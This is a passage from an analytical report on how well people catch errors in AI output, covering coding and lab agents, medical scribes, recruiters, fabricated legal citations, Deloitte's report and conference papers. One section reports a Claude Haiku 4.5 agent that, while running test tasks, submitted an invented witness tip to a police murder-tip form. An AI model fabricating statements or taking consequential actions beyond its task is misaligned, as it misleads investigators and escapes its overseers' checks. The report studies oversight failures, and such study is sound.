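The fix rate is a better guide to missed defects than the rate of undone changes. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues used human annotators and a language model to judge whether each fix repaired the earlier change. Kraishan searched later commits to the file that had changed most for wording typical of undoing a change, but such a commit may have undone something else, and projects also undo changes for reasons other than defects. Neither study can separate code quality from the difficulty of the tasks people gave each agent, and both cover agents from the first half of 2025 or slightly later. The Claude Code fix rate is based on only 63 changes.

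*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) counts bugs directly, though its figure for people needs care. Half of the bugs in its test were ones that human reviewers had found before merging, and the other half came to light only afterwards. People therefore "caught" 50% because the researchers built the test that way. An AI reviewer based on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5, limited to its five most important findings per change, found 79.6% of the first half and 64.2% of the second. Together, people and the AI would have caught

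$$0.5 \times 100\% + 0.5 \times 64.2\% \approx 82\%.$$

The AI found nearly two thirds of the bugs that people had missed, but missed a fifth of those that people had found. This is a good argument for using both people and AI, but these figures don't show how many false alarms someone would have to sort through. The test also excludes bugs that nobody has found.

### One scientist and a team of agents

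Luthra and colleagues audited X-ray experiments that have a more complete record, because the team kept every message. One scientist instructed a lead agent, which passed work to specialist agents that ran the instrument, analysed the data, chose the next measurement and drew live plots. The audit found 392 corrections across three sessions.

| | Errors introduced | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| Scientist | 21 | 57 |
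| Lead agent | 190 | 176 |
| Specialist agents | 145 | 159 |
| Unknown | 36 | – |

The scientist caught 53 of the 335 errors that agents were known to have introduced, or 16%. The agents caught 19 of the scientist's 21 errors, which were mostly slips such as naming the wrong data folder or giving a value that was off by a factor of ten. The 16% isn't a standard catch rate, because agents may have corrected some errors before the scientist could see them, and errors that everyone missed aren't counted. The scientist personally fixed only one error in three sessions.

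The scientist mainly contributed a sense of what the results should look like. In one case, the scientist asked for measurements as little as 0.01 mm apart, and the lead agent confirmed that the setting was in place. But the live map showed that the points still lay on a 0.05 mm grid, and a specialist agent then found and corrected the fault in the program. The scientist also noticed that the measurements had drifted towards the wrong crystal structure, and that the analysis had assigned directions to data with no real signal.

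The agents had checked code and logs, but the scientist looked at the outcome. Similarly, a recruiter could look at which candidates the hiring agent has rejected, rather than just confirming that it has instructions to ignore career breaks.

The three sessions produced about 6.6 million tokens (the word fragments in which language models write), or roughly five million words. At 250 words a minute, reading them all would take over 300 hours, while the sessions had little more than 50 active hours. Plots let one person follow the work without reading everything, but that person could catch only the errors that showed up in the plots.

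AI models identified and linked the corrections. A human annotator rechecked samples and confirmed between 62% and 86% of the chains of events, so the counts are approximate. A different scientist might also have caught more or fewer errors.

### Doctors and AI-written notes

An AI scribe listens to a medical appointment and drafts the note, which the clinician then edits. Memon, Brand and colleagues (2026), in *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, evaluated a 16-week trial with 100 clinicians in Australian outpatient clinics. Of the 43 who answered a survey, 47% reported seeing hallucinations, such as drug allergies, blood pressure readings or smoking habits that nobody had mentioned. A fifth of those, about four people, said this happened frequently.

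The 47% says little about how many notes contained something invented. The average clinician used the scribe for 75 appointments. Even if only one note in 100 contained a hallucination, the chance of meeting at least one would be

$$1 - 0.99^{75} \approx 53\%.$$

This fits with a small check in which a senior clinician compared 18 drafts with transcripts and rated them 4.83 out of 5 on average for being free of hallucinations. The survey also includes only the hallucinations clinicians noticed, so a careless reader would have reported fewer than a careful one.

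A further 16% of respondents reported bias. In their examples, the scribe tended to favour certain diagnoses and their typical features, or emphasised a patient's minor problems over the important ones. The examples do not concern unequal treatment of groups. Neither result shows whether clinicians would notice if the scribe described, for example, women's pain differently from men's.

Memon and colleagues also state that clinicians accepted 58% of the output without changes, but this figure measures word overlap between the draft and the final note in 21 pairs. It doesn't show whether doctors caught errors, since a doctor could correct a wrong dose and keep nearly every other word, or rewrite half the note for style and leave the wrong dose in.

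In one published excerpt, an AI scribe's draft advised avoiding antibiotics unless absolutely necessary, and the clinician made a useful edit, adding that the patient should continue a daily preventive antibiotic until surgery. The scribe can't include what nobody says aloud, so the clinician has to remember what is missing.

Checking a draft gets harder as the doctor's memory of the conversation fades. One doctor found a long passage in a note, couldn't recall whether the conversation had taken place, and trusted the draft. The same doctor thought double-checking "could take just as long" as writing the note. Another said that "busy doctors don't check things" and worried that people would stop looking once they got used to the tool. Although 84% of respondents felt the tool made them more efficient, the trial didn't measure how long they spent reviewing drafts.

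An error in a treatment plan can matter more than one in a patient's smoking history. Satheakeerthy, Jesudason and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-assisted medical documentation*, had a language model complete 20 unfinished notes from eye clinics and judged six of the plans unsafe. In one case, the doctor had planned to remove a tube in the operating theatre, but the model suggested that the patient return in six months. That suggestion looks normal on the page. The experiment used an older model and did not test whether a clinician would have caught the error.

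### Recruiters who feel in control

*Resume-ing Control* (Surati, Bellini and Black, 2026) reports interviews with 22 American recruiters who used generative AI. Most were confident that they made the decisions themselves. Yet they used AI to write job descriptions, interview questions and scoring guides, to filter applications and to summarise interviews, and they often accepted the results without checking them.

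An agent approved 15% of one recruiter's applicants, and she said she could "almost blindly" move them to the next interview. She still felt in control because she was responsible and the agent did only what she told it to. Another recruiter saw no need to double-check the applicants the software had filtered out, so she would be unlikely to notice a wrongful rejection.

Interview summaries often received little more attention. One recruiter passed them to the hiring manager and said that people very rarely went back to the transcript, so they might miss a good answer that the summary left out.

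Several recruiters thought that AI would reduce bias. But many also distrusted applications that looked too polished, suspecting that candidates had written them with AI, and relied instead on gut feeling and cultural fit. Surati and colleagues warn that this could bring back the prejudice that the software was meant to remove. Human review could also introduce bias, as it did in some of the experiments.

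These accounts probably describe the recruiters' habits fairly well, since few people would falsely admit to not checking. They can't show how often the software was wrong or whether the company hired worse people as a result. The sample may also be unusual, because only 19 of the 560 people contacted through LinkedIn took part.

### Loss of skill

Surati and colleagues also conclude from the interviews that recruiters, especially junior ones, are losing skill in judging applicants. Some recruiters had learned from AI, for example by having it explain technical job descriptions in plain language. The study did not test either claim. Recruiters who have lost the ability to spot a weak candidate may not know it, and junior recruiters may never have had that ability.

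The colonoscopy study described earlier comes closer to a measurement. After doctors began using AI routinely, they found growths in about a fifth fewer of the examinations they did without it. But the study had no control group, and the doctors were doing the task themselves rather than supervising an agent.

People can struggle to review an agent's work because it is unfamiliar, even if they haven't lost any skill. The developer who struggled to change a font size might have had the same trouble with a colleague's code. Smaller changes and better explanations should help if the work is unfamiliar, but a developer whose skill has faded needs to write code again.

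## Case reports of expert review failing or succeeding

Interviews and usage logs show how people usually review an AI system's work. Case reports cover far fewer events, but courts, agencies and companies sometimes publish enough detail about an error for outsiders to work out who should have caught it and why they didn't. Most published cases involve invented references, and only a few involve agents.

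### Invented citations in court filings

Damien Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about false AI-generated material in legal filings. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that the database contained 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026. New cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin attributes the fall largely to better AI models and tools.

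Part of the fall may only reflect how long it takes to find cases. Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, listed 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026. If the quarterly figures go by the date of the decision, the database now contains about 1,630 decisions that courts had issued by that day. Charlotin would have found more than 150 of them later, so the count for recent quarters will probably rise.

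The total also includes people who represented themselves, so not every case is a failure of expert review. *Mata v. Avianca*, the best-known case, is such a failure. In 2023 two New York lawyers filed a document that cited at least six decisions that ChatGPT had made up. When the court and the opposing side questioned the decisions, the lawyers got copies from ChatGPT, which were also fake, and submitted them. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000, mainly because they had defended the false citations instead of correcting them.

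Large firms have made similar mistakes. In *Lacey v. State Farm*, a 2025 California case, a lawyer used AI tools to prepare an outline and sent it to colleagues at K&L Gates, an international firm working for the same client. They turned the outline into a brief without knowing that AI had produced some of the citations, and nobody at either firm checked them. About nine of the 27 citations were wrong, and at least two of the cited decisions did not exist. Michael Wilner, the former judge handling the dispute, wrote that the brief had almost persuaded him. He discovered the problem when he tried to read the decisions it cited. After he asked about two of them, the lawyers removed those two and sent back a brief that still contained at least six AI errors. Wilner ordered the firms to pay about $31,000.

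A 2026 Delaware case involved a similar chain of lawyers. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a federal magistrate judge found three lawyers at fault for a brief with invented authorities, but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two. The third was local counsel, the lawyer through whom an out-of-state team files its documents. He accepted responsibility even though he had received the brief at the last minute. His signature suggested that another lawyer had checked the filing, but he probably didn't have time to check it.

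An attempt to correct an error can also leave most of it in place. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes *Leiske v. Kidd*, another Delaware dispute. In January 2026 the defendants complained that the plaintiffs' brief contained made-up quotations and legal claims that the cited cases didn't support. The next day, the plaintiffs' lawyer admitted using an AI tool to revise the brief without verifying the citations, and filed a corrected version. The new version dropped the quotation marks but still described the cases wrongly. The lawyer had fixed what the defendants made easy to find, much as the lawyers in California did.

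This kind of error is harder to notice than an invented case, because the cited case is real and a search finds it. Reviewers still need to read the case even when they use specialised research tools. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites hallucination rates of 17 to 33% even for tools that retrieve real legal sources.

### Two judges who withdrew their own orders

In July 2025 two US federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew orders after lawyers in the cases noticed false quotations and other errors in them. Wingate's order had temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in public schools. Senator Chuck Grassley asked the judges for an explanation and published their answers in October.

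An intern in Neals's office had used ChatGPT for legal research, against the office's rules. In Wingate's office, a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft the order. Both judges said that a draft had gone out by mistake before the usual review. That review might well have caught the errors, so these cases are poor evidence of how well a judge or clerk spots invented material when looking for it.

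Wingate responded by requiring that a second clerk check every draft and that staff attach printed copies of all cited decisions. The printed copies are probably the more useful change, because nobody has to decide which citations look suspicious. Neither change helps if a draft can still skip the review. To prevent that, the filing software would have to reject any order without a completed citation check.

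### Deloitte's report to the Australian government

In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review an IT system that automatically penalises jobseekers. The contract was worth A$439,000, according to Storyboard18's *Deloitte to repay Australian govt over flawed $440,000 report aided by AI*. In its report, Deloitte criticised the system's rules, among other things, for being hard to trace back to the legislation.

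According to Information Age's *Deloitte to refund government over AI errors*, Deloitte's report cited academic reports that don't exist and misspelled the name of a judge it quoted. CFO Dive adds that the report contained a made-up quotation from a federal court judgment.

Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, identified these errors, which Deloitte could have caught before delivering the report and the department before publishing it. The report is dated 4 July 2025, and a letter from the Department of Finance refers to a newspaper article about the suspected AI use published seven weeks later, on 22 August. In emails released by DEWR, a deputy secretary attached a journalist's enquiry and asked Deloitte for an answer by the end of the day. The department therefore seems to have learned of the errors from the press.

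Deloitte acknowledged that it had used generative AI and agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. In September 2025 it produced a revised report with what DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) called "a small number of corrections to references and footnotes". DEWR replaced that version in February 2026 to make further corrections. It is unclear whether these concerned AI errors, but the first round of corrections had missed some errors even though everyone involved knew by then that the references needed checking.

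An accounting professor told CFO Dive that people should review AI output as if an intern had prepared it. That advice may lead reviewers to look for the wrong errors. An intern might misread a court judgment but would rarely invent a quotation from one, so a partner used to checking interns' work might examine the argument closely and accept the footnotes without checking them.

### Papers that passed peer review

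NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, has several experts review each paper. In January 2026 GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, reported that it had run its citation checker on the 4,841 papers accepted for the 2025 conference and found more than 100 invented references in about 50 of them. Some of the references mixed details of real papers with made-up authors or titles.

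The papers' authors should have caught the wrong references first, since they were supposed to have read the work they cited. The reviewers also saw the reference lists, but their main task was to judge the methods and results. The organisers replied that a wrong reference does not necessarily invalidate a paper. That is true, and it may also be why the reviewers didn't check the references.

Spot checks would not have been a reliable remedy. Suppose a paper has 40 references and two are invented. A reviewer who looks up ten at random will miss both with probability

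$$\frac{30}{40} \times \frac{29}{39} \approx 56\%.$$

Software can look up all 40, and a person then needs to examine only those it can't find.

GPTZero checked every accepted paper, and its software detected at least one invented reference in about 1% of them. We still don't know what share of invented references the reviewers caught, because they may have spotted some in other submissions and rejected those papers or asked the authors to correct them.

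### A false tip to the police

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 was generating and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, one of which was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that the agent filled in the tip form, claimed to remember "someone matching the description" near the scene, and asked the police to get in touch.

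The agent's instructions, a form of a priori control, ruled out logins, new accounts, purchases, giving out personal data and sending anything destructive. They did not forbid submitting forms, a gap that is easy to see afterwards. On this site, a made-up entry in a seemingly harmless contact form amounted to a false witness statement.

Apparently nobody had to approve each form before the agent sent it. Even an approval step might not have been enough if the request had said only "submit form". In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, reviewers who saw only a short description of the action approved 55% of unsafe requests. A reviewer would have needed to see the website and the full text of the tip, and to know that the agent had witnessed nothing.

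The tip did not reach the homicide investigators. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them, and then found it marked as spam in the site's records. They didn't explain why, so the filter may have detected something odd or stopped the tip by chance.

Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the agent sent it, and told the police nine days later. The police called the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of this and similar cases as minimal. That is fair, but a spam filter, not Anthropic's own checks, stopped the tip. If the filter had let it through, investigators could have spent more than two months on a false lead before anyone warned them.

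Human review worked better in another incident that month. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes how a person reviewing code for an open-source project refused harmful code from an agent the institute was testing.

### Benefit officials and a score that used nationality

Documented cases of bias usually come from investigations of whole systems, often years later. An older example is the Dutch tax authority's handling of childcare benefits. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) explains that from 2013 the authority used a self-learning model to score applications for the risk of errors and fraud. The inputs included whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Officials reviewed the highest-scoring applications by hand, but the system gave them no reason for a high score.

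An official saw one family's application and a warning that it was risky. Nothing in the file showed whether a Dutch family with the same income and paperwork would have scored lower. Even an official who judged every application correctly could not have removed this bias, because the model's scores had already determined which families faced an investigation. The officials' approval, like the low override rates at other public agencies, was not evidence that anyone had checked the system for bias.

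In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found the tax authority's use of nationality discriminatory, and it later fined the tax authority €2.75 million for this and other misuse of nationality data. In the wider scandal, the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud and demanded large repayments, and the government resigned over it in January 2021. Harsh repayment rules and separate fraud investigations also contributed to the harm, so it is hard to say how much of it the model caused.

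The same problem could arise in the trainee scheme if a filter chose which of the agent's decisions the recruiter reviews. If the filter flagged acceptances of foreign candidates more often than acceptances of German ones, a recruiter who wrongly overrides the same share of the correct acceptances they review in each group would wrongly reject more of the foreign candidates.

### Who checked and who noticed

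| Case | Who should have checked | What would have exposed the error | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Lacey v. State Farm* | Lawyers at two firms | Opening the cited decisions | The former judge handling the dispute |
| *Leiske v. Kidd* | The plaintiffs' lawyer | Reading the cited decisions | The defendants |
| Withdrawn court orders | Law clerks and judges | The usual citation check | Lawyers in the cases |
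| Deloitte's report | Deloitte and the department | Looking up the references | An outside academic |
| Conference papers | Authors and reviewers | Looking up the references | A software company |
| Police tip | Anthropic | The text of the form | Anthropic, after 72 days |
| Dutch benefits | Officials and their managers | Comparing scores by nationality | Outside investigators |

In the cases with invented references, anyone could have found the error in a few minutes by looking up the source. People didn't do this, often because someone they trusted had already handled the document. The lawyers at K&L Gates relied on their colleagues, and the Australian department probably relied on Deloitte.

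This is why extra reviewers can add little. In the earlier calculation, two independent reviewers who each caught 40% of errors caught 64% together. If the second assumes that the first has checked the references, together they still catch only 40% of invented references, and they could catch fewer if the first checks less carefully because a second will follow.

The people who noticed the errors mostly had a reason to doubt the document. Opposing lawyers gain from finding a mistake, and Rudge knew the research Deloitte claimed to cite. An organisation could imitate this by giving one reviewer the job of finding errors and some credit for each one. We can't tell from these cases how well that would work, because the errors that opposing lawyers miss go unreported.

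A rejected candidate in the trainee scheme has as strong a reason to find a mistake as an opposing lawyer, but can't see the agent's summary or its search log. The recruiter can see both but gains nothing by finding an error. The employer could require the recruiter to attach the register entry to each file, as Wingate's staff now attach cited decisions. An attached entry shows that somebody found the source, whereas a signature shows only approval. This requirement would help against a false "registration confirmed", but not against bias between groups.

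### Why the cases can't give a catch rate

The number of published failures depends on three things that are usually unknown:

$$P = N(1-c)v.$$

Here $N$ is the number of errors in the drafts, $c$ is the catch rate and $v$ is the share of missed errors that become public. If 60 cases become public, there could have been 5,000 errors, with a catch rate of 98% and 60% of the missed errors becoming public. There could also have been 150 errors, with a catch rate of 20% and half of the missed errors becoming public. A reader could not tell from the list of cases whether the experts were excellent or poor at catching errors.

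Charlotin's database has this limit by design, because it covers only cases in which a court has addressed the problem, not all fake citations or all use of AI in filings. He told Robert that he doesn't think there are "that many cases, all things considered", and he is probably right, given how many documents lawyers file. But a small number of cases doesn't show that lawyers check carefully, and the number could fall without lawyers checking any better. Better models would reduce $N$, as Charlotin suggests. A shift from invented cases to real cases with wrong descriptions would reduce $v$, so the published total would fall even if lawyers missed just as many errors as before.

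Most successful reviews go unreported. A lawyer who deletes a false citation before filing has no reason to tell anyone, so a collection of cases will make experts look worse than they are. Organisations could correct this by logging the errors their reviewers catch, though they would still need to plant known errors to estimate how many the reviewers miss.

The explanations also call for some caution, because they often come from people accounting for their own mistakes. The judges attributed the use of AI to an intern and a clerk, which may be accurate, but outsiders can't check what usually happened in those offices. Coverage also varies by country. Robert notes that Charlotin's is particularly strong for the United States because court information is more accessible there, so a country with few entries may just have less accessible courts.

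Such a collection is much less likely to include a case of bias than an invented reference. Anyone can search for a court decision and find that it doesn't exist, and a journalist can explain the error in one sentence. Bias usually shows up only when someone compares many decisions, and the organisation that made those decisions often owns the data. The Dutch model had been in use for years before the regulator published its findings. So even if published hallucinations outnumbered published cases of bias by hundreds to one, that wouldn't show that bias is rarer or that experts are better at catching it.
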